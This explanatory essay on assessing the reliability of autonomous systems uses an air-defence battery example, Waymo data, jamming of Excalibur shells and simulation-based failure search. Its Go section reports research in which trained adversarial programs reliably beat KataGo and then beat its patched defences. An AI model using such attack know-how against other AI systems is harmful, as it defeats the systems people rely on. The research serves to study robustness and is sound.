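Testers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but that brings back the original problem. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would be rarer than one in a billion hours. If the true rate were instead one in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

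Cheap AI-written code has recently revived interest in the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that the high cost of writing each program several times used to confine the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Lower costs do not make the versions independent, however, and programs written by the same AI model could well contain the same errors.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

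The 95% in the upper bound means that a battery with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean that this particular battery has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To calculate that chance, an assessor has to start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results using Bayes' theorem.

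Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives the probability of the event that people care about, such as surviving the next flight. They start with an observer who has no idea what the failure rate is. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has a chance of exactly one half of running that long again without failure. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before the odds of its completing another billion were even.

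The same reasoning applies to the battery, with tracks in place of hours. But when there are no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Here are three assessors who see the same 3,000 clean tracks:

| Belief before the tests | Expected unintended engagements in the campaign | Chance of none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 3.3 | 23% |
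| Every rate from 0 to 1 in 10,000 is equally likely, and nothing higher is possible | 0.5 | 65% |
| There is a 50% chance that the battery never errs; otherwise, every rate is equally likely | 0.001 | More than 99.9% |

The tests lowered the second assessor's expected number of unintended engagements only from 0.50 to 0.48, because 3,000 tracks are too few to distinguish between such low rates.

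The third assessor's near-certainty is more worrying because it comes from a prior that looks cautious, an even split between a perfect battery and one with an unknown error rate. Most of the "unknown" half consists of terrible batteries, which fire on 10%, 50% or 90% of non-hostile aircraft. The tests easily rule these out, and nearly all the belief moves to the perfect battery. The prior gave almost no weight to the cases that matter most, such as a battery that errs once in 5,000 tracks.

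An estimate of reliability can also rest almost entirely on strong prior beliefs that are stated openly. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer has to start with a 46% chance that it will, so the tests raise the estimate by four percentage points.

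### Finding the worst prior

Few assessors can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend only a narrower claim. The method considers all the priors that agree with that claim and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the method's purpose as preventing dangerously optimistic claims.

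*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots whose catastrophic failures are too rare to observe. A typical assertion in the paper is 90% confidence that a failure probability is below one in 1,000. Strigini and Povyakalo had proved that for an assertion of this form, the worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the battery wrongly fires on no more than one track in 10,000, but doesn't say how high the rate might be otherwise. Before any tests, the worst case is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that the battery fires on every track. The assessor would then have to expect about 1,000 unintended engagements in the campaign.

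After 3,000 clean tracks, the calculation changes:

1. A battery that fires on everything could not have passed, so that possibility disappears. A rate only slightly above one in 10,000 would easily survive the tests but add little harm. The most damaging place for the 10% lies in between, at about one in 2,240.
2. A battery that errs once in 10,000 tracks passes all the tests with probability 0.74, and one that errs once in 2,240 passes with probability 0.26.
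3. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.667 and 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026. The chance that the battery is the worse kind is therefore 0.026 / 0.693, or about 3.8%.
4. The average failure rate is 0.962 × 1/10,000 + 0.038 × 1/2,240, or about 1.13 in 10,000.

The assessor can now expect at most 1.1 unintended engagements in the campaign, compared with 10 at the ordinary upper bound. The tests were useful because they ruled out the disastrous possibilities that the assessor had been unwilling to exclude.

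The tests do much less to support the claim that the battery will complete a whole campaign without an unintended engagement. Salako and Zhao (2022) report in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that Strigini and Povyakalo looked for the smallest probability that the next *m* operations will all succeed. For the battery and its campaign of 10,000 tracks, this guaranteed probability is 33% before the tests and 35% after them. A battery with an error rate of one in 10,000 tracks would have a 37% chance of completing the campaign without an unintended engagement, and 3,000 tests are too few to show that the error rate is lower than that.

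The result still depends on the original assertion. If the assessor is 90% confident only of a rate below one in 1,000, the worst-case expectation after the same tests is about 10 engagements. The 90% might come from the developer's record. By a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone who starts out ignorant and then sees *n* successes in *n* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight earlier systems that all proved to err less than once in 10,000 tracks would give exactly 90%. Hardly any developer of air-defence software could produce such a record, and the formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

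Salako and Zhao extend the method to tests that may not be independent. Salako (2025) also extends it in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving new worst-case probabilities that a system will operate without failure in the future.

### Self-driving cars: buying more exposure

A company can gather more evidence about its driverless cars by putting more of them on the road, in the same traffic they will face in regular use. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it caused no more deaths per mile than American drivers, who were then causing about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock estimated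 that 100 test cars driving around the clock would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

That distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for which parts of each city its cars use most:

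| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used the same general approach over 56.7 million miles.

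IIHS's independent analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. US motor insurers fund the institute. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on roughly 50 million driverless miles. The institute's president said the result applied "on a limited scale", and the institute called for a better federal system for monitoring automated vehicles.

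The assumptions behind the rule of three are also hard to meet here. Waymo combines the results of many software releases, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. Its comparison leaves out motorways, and its current cities get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures are therefore strong evidence about Waymo's service so far, but weaker evidence about how its latest software would perform on a snowy motorway.

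They also cannot yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so there is very little to compare. Waymo acknowledges that it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result and does not report fatal crashes separately. It points instead to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

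The record is not free of deaths either. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. If that is the only death counted, the rule-of-three figure of 275 million miles rises to about 435 million. Whether it should count depends on the definition used. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a similar problem in Dallas, where another car struck a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo. Waymo generally counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but includes deaths that its software may have had no chance to prevent. There are so few deaths that one or two such decisions could change the result.

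## What happens to the estimate when an opponent chooses the conditions?

Hardly anyone tries to make a Waymo crash, so a mile driven last year is good evidence about a similar mile next year. An enemy, however, will look for the conditions in which the air-defence battery performs worst and try to create them as often as possible.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose that the battery meets several kinds of condition, and that condition *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of its non-hostile tracks. If the battery wrongly fires on a track in that condition with probability *pᵢ*, its overall failure rate is

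*p* = Σ *qᵢpᵢ*

In ordinary reliability work, nature or customers determine the shares, and engineers can estimate them from records. The weather, for example, determines how often a flood barrier faces a storm. In war, the enemy can change the shares. If it could choose them freely, it would always create the condition with the highest *pᵢ*, and the overall rate would rise to that figure. In practice, its choice is limited because jamming, for example, takes power, reveals the jammer's position and may disrupt the enemy's own radios. The overall rate therefore moves towards the highest *pᵢ* the enemy can bring about, and how far it moves depends on the enemy's means.

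The test team jammed identification signals on 30 tracks, and the battery fired on none of them. The zero-failure calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, on the failure rate for jammed tracks. If the enemy jams half of the 10,000 tracks in the campaign, the tests are compatible with as many as 5,000 × 9.5% = 475 unintended engagements on those tracks. The pooled bound, which treated all 3,000 test tracks alike, gave at most 10 unintended engagements for the whole campaign.

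| Share of campaign tracks that the enemy jams | Unintended engagements at the upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| 1%, as in the tests | 10 |
| 10% | 95 |
| 50% | 475 |
| 100% | 950 |

The calculation for the last three rows assumes that the battery errs only on jammed tracks. Adding the bound for ordinary tracks would raise the third figure to 480. That would be too cautious, because a battery with error rates at both bounds would have had only a 0.25% chance of passing all the tests.

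The figure of 475 is an upper bound, not a forecast, and it is high mainly because the team tested so few jammed tracks. The battery made no mistakes under jamming in the tests, and it might make none in the campaign. An assessor who began with no idea of the failure rate under jamming would use the previous section's formula for an ignorant observer and expect the battery to fire on one jammed track in 32, or about 156 unintended engagements. An assessor who knew that the software relied on speed and route when the signals failed might justify a much lower estimate.

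About 1,500 jammed tracks without a failure would bring the bound back down to 10 unintended engagements, as long as jamming is a single condition. Suppose the team sent false identification replies on 10 of the 30 jammed tracks and masked the real replies with noise on the other 20. The upper bound on the failure rate under false replies is then 26%, and an enemy who used them on half of the tracks could cause up to about 1,300 unintended engagements. For a kind of interference the team never tried, the test results give no bound below 100%.

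### Adjusting a bound to a new mix of conditions

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solved the general problem of a test profile that differs from the operational profile. They had nuclear reactors in mind, where the protection system must respond to several types of incident and nobody knows exactly how often each will occur.

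The new bound is the highest overall failure rate, under the new profile, that is consistent with having seen no failures in the tests. If each condition has had at least a few tests, this rate depends only on the condition with the largest ratio of its new share to its share of the tests. Multiplying the ordinary bound by that ratio gives a good approximation. For the battery, jamming grows from 1% of tracks to 50%, a ratio of 50, so the bound rises from 10 unintended engagements to 500. The approximation always errs on the high side, and the exact bound here is 475.

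Discarding tests that no longer fit gives the same result. Only 30 of the team's 3,000 tracks were jammed, so the largest sample with jamming on half its tracks is 60 tracks, the 30 jammed ones and 30 of the others. By the rule of three, 60 tracks without a failure give a bound of 5%, which is again 500 in the campaign.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of demand, with only six tests of the rarest type. If that type makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the upper bound on the system's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 4%. An earlier formula by the engineer Wolfgang Ehrenberger gives about 0.2% for the same case, which is far too low.

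Their remedy is to add tests where the profile is uncertain. In the example, 300 extra tests of the rare type would hold the bound to about 0.22%, and 300 extra tests of all five types would keep it at 0.1%. This is affordable when the uncertainty is modest. But if all that the testers know is that any condition could reach some maximum share, they need about

3 × (maximum share) / (target failure rate)

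clean tests of every condition. Suppose the enemy could bring any one of 20 conditions to half of the battery's tracks. To keep the overall rate below one in 1,000, the team would need 1,500 clean tracks in each, or 30,000 in total. This is ten times the original programme, and it still protects only against the 20 conditions on the list.

### Allowing for the enemy's costs

Assuming the worst mix of conditions ignores the resources an attacker needs to produce it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who can shift the probabilities of different outcomes but needs more resources the further they move from normal. It measures the shift by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The attacker's best choice is to multiply the normal probability of each outcome by e^(θ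 × harm) and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Here θ is the attacker's gain from harm relative to the resources the attack requires.

For the battery, a jammed track counts as one unit of harm and any other track as zero. In testing, 1% of tracks were jammed. The enemy jams 7% of tracks at θ = 2, half at θ = 4.6, and 92% at θ = 7. The estimate is the ordinary average at θ = 0 and approaches the worst case as θ increases. But the defender doesn't know the enemy's θ, and a cheaper jammer could raise it suddenly.

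### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

An enemy can also raise the *pᵢ* by inventing better attacks. The Excalibur, an American artillery shell, shows how quickly this can happen. It steers itself by GPS, a signal that an enemy can disrupt, although it is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition because soldiers choose the target.

DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* (2014) reports that the latest version of the shell had an estimated reliability of 97% in an operational test in Arizona, against a requirement of 90%. Half of the shells landed within 2 metres of the aim point, compared with the 10 metres the Army required. The shell achieved the required accuracy with or without GPS jamming, although the public summary doesn't describe how strong the jamming was or what form it took.

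The shell's hit rate fell sharply in Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, wrote in a statement to Congress that Excalibur at first had a "70% efficiency rate hitting targets", which fell to 6% after six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jamming (reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system*, 2024). The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments and reported that Ukraine had stopped using some Western weapons because they had become less effective. According to TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*, the newspaper reported that more than 50% of Excalibur rounds hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10% did some months later. *Russian Jamming Makes Some US Weapons Ineffective in Ukraine* cites a New York Times report of a low of about 5%.

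These accounts agree on the final hit rate but differ on the initial rate and how fast it fell. The Ukrainian assessments relied on what observers could see, and none of the figures comes with a count of shells fired. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 97% from Arizona, which measured whether the shell worked properly, not whether it hit an enemy target. Even so, the fall is much too large to be explained by sloppy counting.

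We can't tell from the hit rate alone whether the Russians jammed more often or more effectively. If jammed shells never hit and the rest still hit 70% of the time, a rate of 6% means jamming reached 91% of the shells. The same rate could result from weaker jamming that reached every shell but let a few hit.

Averages over a period like this are misleading. Suppose gunners fire 100 shells a week, and 70% hit in each of the first six weeks but only 6% in the seventh. (The real decline was presumably more gradual.) The pooled hit rate is 61%, about ten times what the gunners should now expect. Patt also told Congress that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. If that is even roughly right for the battery, the conditions being tested would change before the month spent collecting 3,000 clean tracks was over.

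### Attacks on Go programs

War produces poor data on how much an opponent can raise a failure rate. Researchers have measured this effect much more precisely in the board game Go, where they can repeat the same contest thousands of times.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player. The attacking program could run KataGo's neural network on any position and use the output, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

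The first attack made KataGo end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, though training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule, then trained another attacker against the patched program. The new attacker got KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without looking ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than the best humans. The unpatched program still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move.

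Human amateurs easily beat these attackers at Go. KataGo's record against strong players did not reveal the weakness because strong players rarely created the ring-shaped groups that exposed it. In the weighted sum, these groups had a very high *pᵢ* and a *qᵢ* that stayed close to zero until an opponent appeared who could create them in almost every game.

KataGo's developer began training it on examples of the ring attack in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

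- Training on examples stopped the original attacker completely. But after further training, which took 8% as much computing as the defence, the attacker's win rate went back up from 0% to 92%. A May 2024 version of KataGo, with more of this training, still lost 56% of games to a new attacker when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to learn from each other. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, yet the last attacker won 42% of games at the same high search setting. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, but only 4% at 4,096.
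- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and they thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But as of 2024, newly trained attackers had beaten all three defended programs. For the battery, a clean result against last year's jamming is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, even if the engineers have trained the software on that same jamming.

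The comparison with war is imperfect, since an enemy would be more limited than KataGo's attackers in some ways and less limited in others. The attackers could practise for as long as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo. An enemy would first have to capture a battery or build a good imitation, and each attempt in battle would give the defenders a chance to notice and respond. But an enemy can jam, deceive and destroy sensors, whereas a Go player can only place stones or pass.

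### Can experts assign a probability to the enemy's choice?

An obvious way to estimate the shares *qᵢ* when they depend on the enemy is to ask intelligence experts how likely the enemy is to make each choice. Terrorism risk specialists argued over this approach for several years.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of attacks with 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a branching diagram of the steps in an attack, with a probability at each branch. Engineers had long used event trees to study nuclear reactor accidents, but some branches in this one were decisions by terrorists, and experts also supplied the probabilities of those decisions.

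The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until the department had corrected its faults. Some were mathematical errors, but the council's main objection was that treating a terrorist's decisions as random events, like earthquakes, ignores how terrorists watch the defences and adjust. The probability that an adversary chooses a course of action, it wrote, should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The council considered probability theory well suited to the task, but it wanted analysts to work out what terrorists would choose, given their aims and what they could observe. In one of the models it proposed, the defender invests, the attacker responds to the visible defences, and the defender then reacts to the attack.

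*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised a simpler method that the department also used, which multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage. But an intelligent attacker makes these factors depend on each other. Suppose an attack on the battery has a 10% chance of success on half of all days and no chance on the others, and that the enemy attacks on half of all days. Multiplying the averages gives a 2.5% chance of a successful attack per day. If the enemy knows on which days an attack can succeed and attacks only then, the chance is 5%.

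Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended the conventional approach in 2010. They argued that expected loss was a useful first indicator of risk, and that any probability, whether of a terrorist attack or a storm, depends on what the assessor knows at the time. Their position has some merit, because an official who has to divide a budget today can only use today's knowledge, and has to prepare for the enemy's choice whether or not anyone estimates it.

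Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with a counterexample:

1. An attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded.
2. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce the deaths from either to 200,000.
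3. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a conventional analysis predicts B and puts the whole budget into defending against it.
4. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A.
5. Defending only against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

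The chance that the attacker picks plan A has risen from zero to 40%, although the defender's knowledge of the two plans hasn't changed. A defender's ranking of the most likely attacks can also become wrong as soon as the attacker learns of it, if the attacker then avoids the top-ranked attacks because the defender will be ready for them. Similarly, a force that trained its battery crews very little against jamming because its experts thought jamming unlikely could make jamming more attractive to an attacker.

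Ezell answered that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) responded that analysts cannot consider what only the terrorists know. It also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts' forecasts of what foreign leaders and combatants would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. It proposed listing every set of probabilities consistent with the defender's knowledge and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. The figure of 475 for the battery follows the same cautious logic.

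Caution of this kind can have serious drawbacks. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar criticism of game theory, the usual mathematics of conflict, which often assumes that opponents calculate perfectly and do the most damaging thing possible. Game theory also tends to assume that each side knows the other's beliefs, which is unrealistic when both are hiding them. The paper presents adversarial risk analysis as an alternative. The analyst takes one side, models how the opponent will decide, and puts a probability distribution on everything unknown about the opponent, including its method of deciding. A computer then draws many imaginary opponents from these distributions and works out what each would do.

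For the battery, the analyst might simulate 1,000 enemies with different aims, equipment and beliefs about the defences. Suppose 200 of them jam no more than the test team did, 500 jam a tenth of the tracks and 300 jam half. If the true failure rate under jamming were 9.5%, the commander should expect about 190 unintended engagements, compared with 475 if the enemy were certain to jam half the tracks.

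This method responds to the critics' main point by deriving the probability of jamming from a model of the enemy's decision. It can also include the enemy's chance to do research first, as in Brown and Cox's example. It needs less input than a full game-theoretic treatment. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) notes that with *n* players, the analyst needs *n* − 1 probability distributions instead of *n*(*n* − 1). *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) tested the method in simulations of a convoy choosing its route through a city during an insurgency, and found that it gave the convoy an advantage.

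But the analyst must still judge the enemy's aims, resources and reasoning, instead of guessing its choice directly. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent's likely action is usually the hardest quantity to obtain. If every enemy the analyst imagines is less inventive than the real one, the estimate of 190 will be too low. Planners can reasonably use it, but the commander should see the 475 estimate alongside it, because that figure does not depend on guessing how the enemy thinks.

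### One weakness across a fleet

These problems are more serious when a force owns many copies of the same system. Suppose it has 100 batteries, each with a 1% chance of failing badly during a campaign. On average, the force would lose one battery's protection. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million.

Now suppose the 1% is the chance that the enemy discovers a weakness in the software all 100 batteries run. The expected number of failures is still one, but there is a 1% chance of losing all of them at once in a common-cause failure. A force can plan for the loss of an occasional battery by keeping a few in reserve, but that doesn't help against a shared weakness if the reserves run the same software.

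The weakness may extend beyond a single product. Isegoria's post describes lower accuracy in GPS-guided rockets as well as Excalibur. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that leaked US documents suggested jamming might also be affecting American guided bombs. These weapons have different makers and purposes but use the same satellite signals. In Go, Wang and colleagues' attack also beat other leading programs that it had never trained against.

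Fielding more copies of a system also adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten batteries each handle 300 tracks without an error, the force has 3,000 error-free tracks for the conditions it happened to meet. But the batteries all run the same software, so they count as one sample of whether it has a weakness that an enemy can exploit. Years of service without incident add little, because an enemy may have found a weakness and be waiting to use it, as Britain waited to use Window. Brown and Cox make the related point that attackers who wait for good odds succeed more often when they do attack.

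Buying batteries with different software would reduce the danger, but separately written programs can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Littlewood and Povyakalo study a system with two software channels, either of which can do the job, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. They assume the assessor cannot be certain that the two channels fail independently. The force would need to find out whether the same trick defeats both types of battery before relying on them to back each other up.

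## How far can simulation and deliberate search for failures stretch the evidence?

Simulation lets the battery's engineers test far more tracks than they could in live trials. But failures that are rare in use are also rare in a faithful simulation, so the engineers might run millions of simulated tracks without seeing a failure. To learn more from fewer runs, they can make failures more common in the simulation or search for them deliberately.

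Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. An engineer repairing faults needs examples of failures, but a commander deciding whether to field the battery needs the probability, which is harder to obtain.

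### Plain simulation

Suppose one random disturbance, such as an error in the radar's measurement of speed, determines whether the battery fires on a non-hostile track. The disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The battery fires whenever the disturbance exceeds 4.5, which happens on about 3.4 in a million non-hostile tracks.

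Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws disturbances from this curve and counts the failures. After *n* runs, the relative error in the estimated failure rate *p* is about 1/√(*np*). For an error of 10%, the engineers need to see about 100 failures, which takes about 29 million runs.

Detailed simulations can be slow. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 simulated runs of a self-driving truck took 26 hours. At that speed, 29 million runs would take more than 40 years.

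### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

1. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of disturbance *x* in normal operation. Choose another density, *g*(*x*), that produces failures much more often.
2. Draw *n* disturbances from *g* and run the simulation with each.
3. Give each failure the weight *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), so that a disturbance that *g* produces 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth of a failure. Runs without a failure count as zero.
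4. Average the results over all *n* runs:

*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*), summed over the runs that failed

In the worked case, a good choice for *g* is the same bell curve centred on 4.5. About half of the runs then fail, and a failure at *x* has the weight e^(10.125 − 4.5*x*), so a failure at *x* = 5 counts for about 4.2 millionths. The average over all runs is 3.4 in a million, and about 500 runs are enough for a 10% error.

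The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the engineers overlook some of the failures. Suppose the battery also fires when the disturbance falls below −4.5. The true rate is then 6.8 in a million, but a simulation centred on 4.5 will practically never produce a disturbance that low. The estimate will be 3.4 in a million, and its estimated error will be small even though half the failures are missing.

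*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration on driverless cars. The researchers trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, when these were most informative. Crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent than in ordinary simulated traffic, and the researchers weighted each crash to compensate. In the basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, they needed an average of 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic.

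Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision that would otherwise have taken more than 20 million on each. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results from ordinary simulated traffic. This does not show whether the simulated traffic matches traffic on real roads. The study varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather.

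### Splitting

Importance sampling works best when engineers already have some idea of where the failures are. Splitting, which structural engineers call subset simulation, needs only a measure of how close each run came to failure. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps:

1. Run a batch of plain simulations and keep the most dangerous tenth. In the worked case, these are the runs with disturbances above about 1.28.
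2. Create a new batch by making small random changes to the runs that remain. Accept changes in a way that preserves the natural mix of disturbances, and reject any that drop back below 1.28.
3. Keep the most dangerous tenth of the new batch, which have disturbances above about 2.33, and repeat.
4. After five rounds, the threshold is about 4.26, and about 34% of the runs in the next batch exceed 4.5.

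Multiplying these proportions gives the failure rate: 0.1⁵ × 0.34 = 3.4 in a million. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least six batches of about 4,700 runs, or 28,000 in total, and may take considerably more because the altered runs resemble the ones they came from. As *SCARCE* (2026) explains, the number of runs needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the rarity. A failure ten times rarer adds about one batch, whereas plain simulation would need ten times as many runs.

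Splitting can also miss failures. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, note that when a system can fail in several separate ways, the runs can become trapped near one of them, making the estimate inaccurate. The battery might fail because of noisy radar or false identification replies, and if the early batches drift towards radar noise, the later ones may never include false replies. Kanjilal and Bect propose keeping runs in several directions at each step. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that companies testing driverless cars already use similar techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables.

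### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early use, in which researchers looked for the most likely flight paths that would lead to a mid-air collision between aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system.

For the battery, it would work like this:

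1. At each moment of a simulated track, an adversary program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the aircraft's measured position.
2. The simulator moves the aircraft forward, lets the battery respond and reports whether it has wrongly fired.
3. The adversary scores more points for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones. If the track ends without a failure, it loses points, and it loses more the further the battery was from firing.
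4. The adversary repeats this over many tracks and learns by trial and error which disturbances score best.

Warner and colleagues tried this on a commercial planning program for self-driving trucks. Another vehicle cut in front of the simulated truck, and the adversary distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The 2,000 plain runs produced no collisions. After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

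That 94.6% measures how effective the adversary is, not how often the truck would crash. By the rule of three, the plain runs show only that the collision rate is below about 0.15% at the simulated noise level. That bound may not apply on the road, because the researchers set the noise at the maximum a sensor specification would allow instead of measuring a real sensor.

The adversary's collisions also tended to follow a single pattern. A second search method, which trained a generative model on increasingly dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its disturbances were more varied and much more likely. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

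The probability of even the most likely failure is only a lower bound on the failure rate. Suppose the search finds a sequence of disturbances that makes the battery fire and occurs on one track in 10 million. If there are 1,000 other such sequences, each a tenth as likely, the total failure rate is about 100 times higher than that.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that neither stress testing nor probability estimation guarantees how a system will perform, because both can miss scenarios. In adaptive stress testing, the simulated adversary's score depends on how likely each disturbance is, and in war the likelihood of jamming depends on the enemy. Engineers can give jamming an arbitrary probability and still find useful failures, but they can't then treat the results as a forecast.

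### When the simulated world is slightly wrong

Now suppose the real disturbance varies 10% more than the simulated one, so its standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1. The true failure rate is then 21.5 in a million, about six times the simulated rate.

| Method | Runs for 10% error | Estimated failures per million tracks | True failures per million tracks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain simulation | 29 million | 3.4 | 21.5 |
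| Splitting | At least 28,000 | 3.4 | 21.5 |
| Importance sampling | 500 | 3.4 | 21.5 |

The chance of at least one unintended engagement over the campaign's 10,000 non-hostile tracks is about 19%, not 3%. More runs, even a million with importance sampling, would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same wrong curve.

Measurements of the real disturbance could reveal it, and about 200 measurements would give the disturbance's standard deviation to within roughly 5%. But an error of 5% would still change the failure rate by a factor of 2.7, and this calculation assumes that the real disturbance follows a bell curve. Almost all of the engineers' data would be on ordinary disturbances, so they would have little evidence that the assumption holds for the extreme ones that cause failures.

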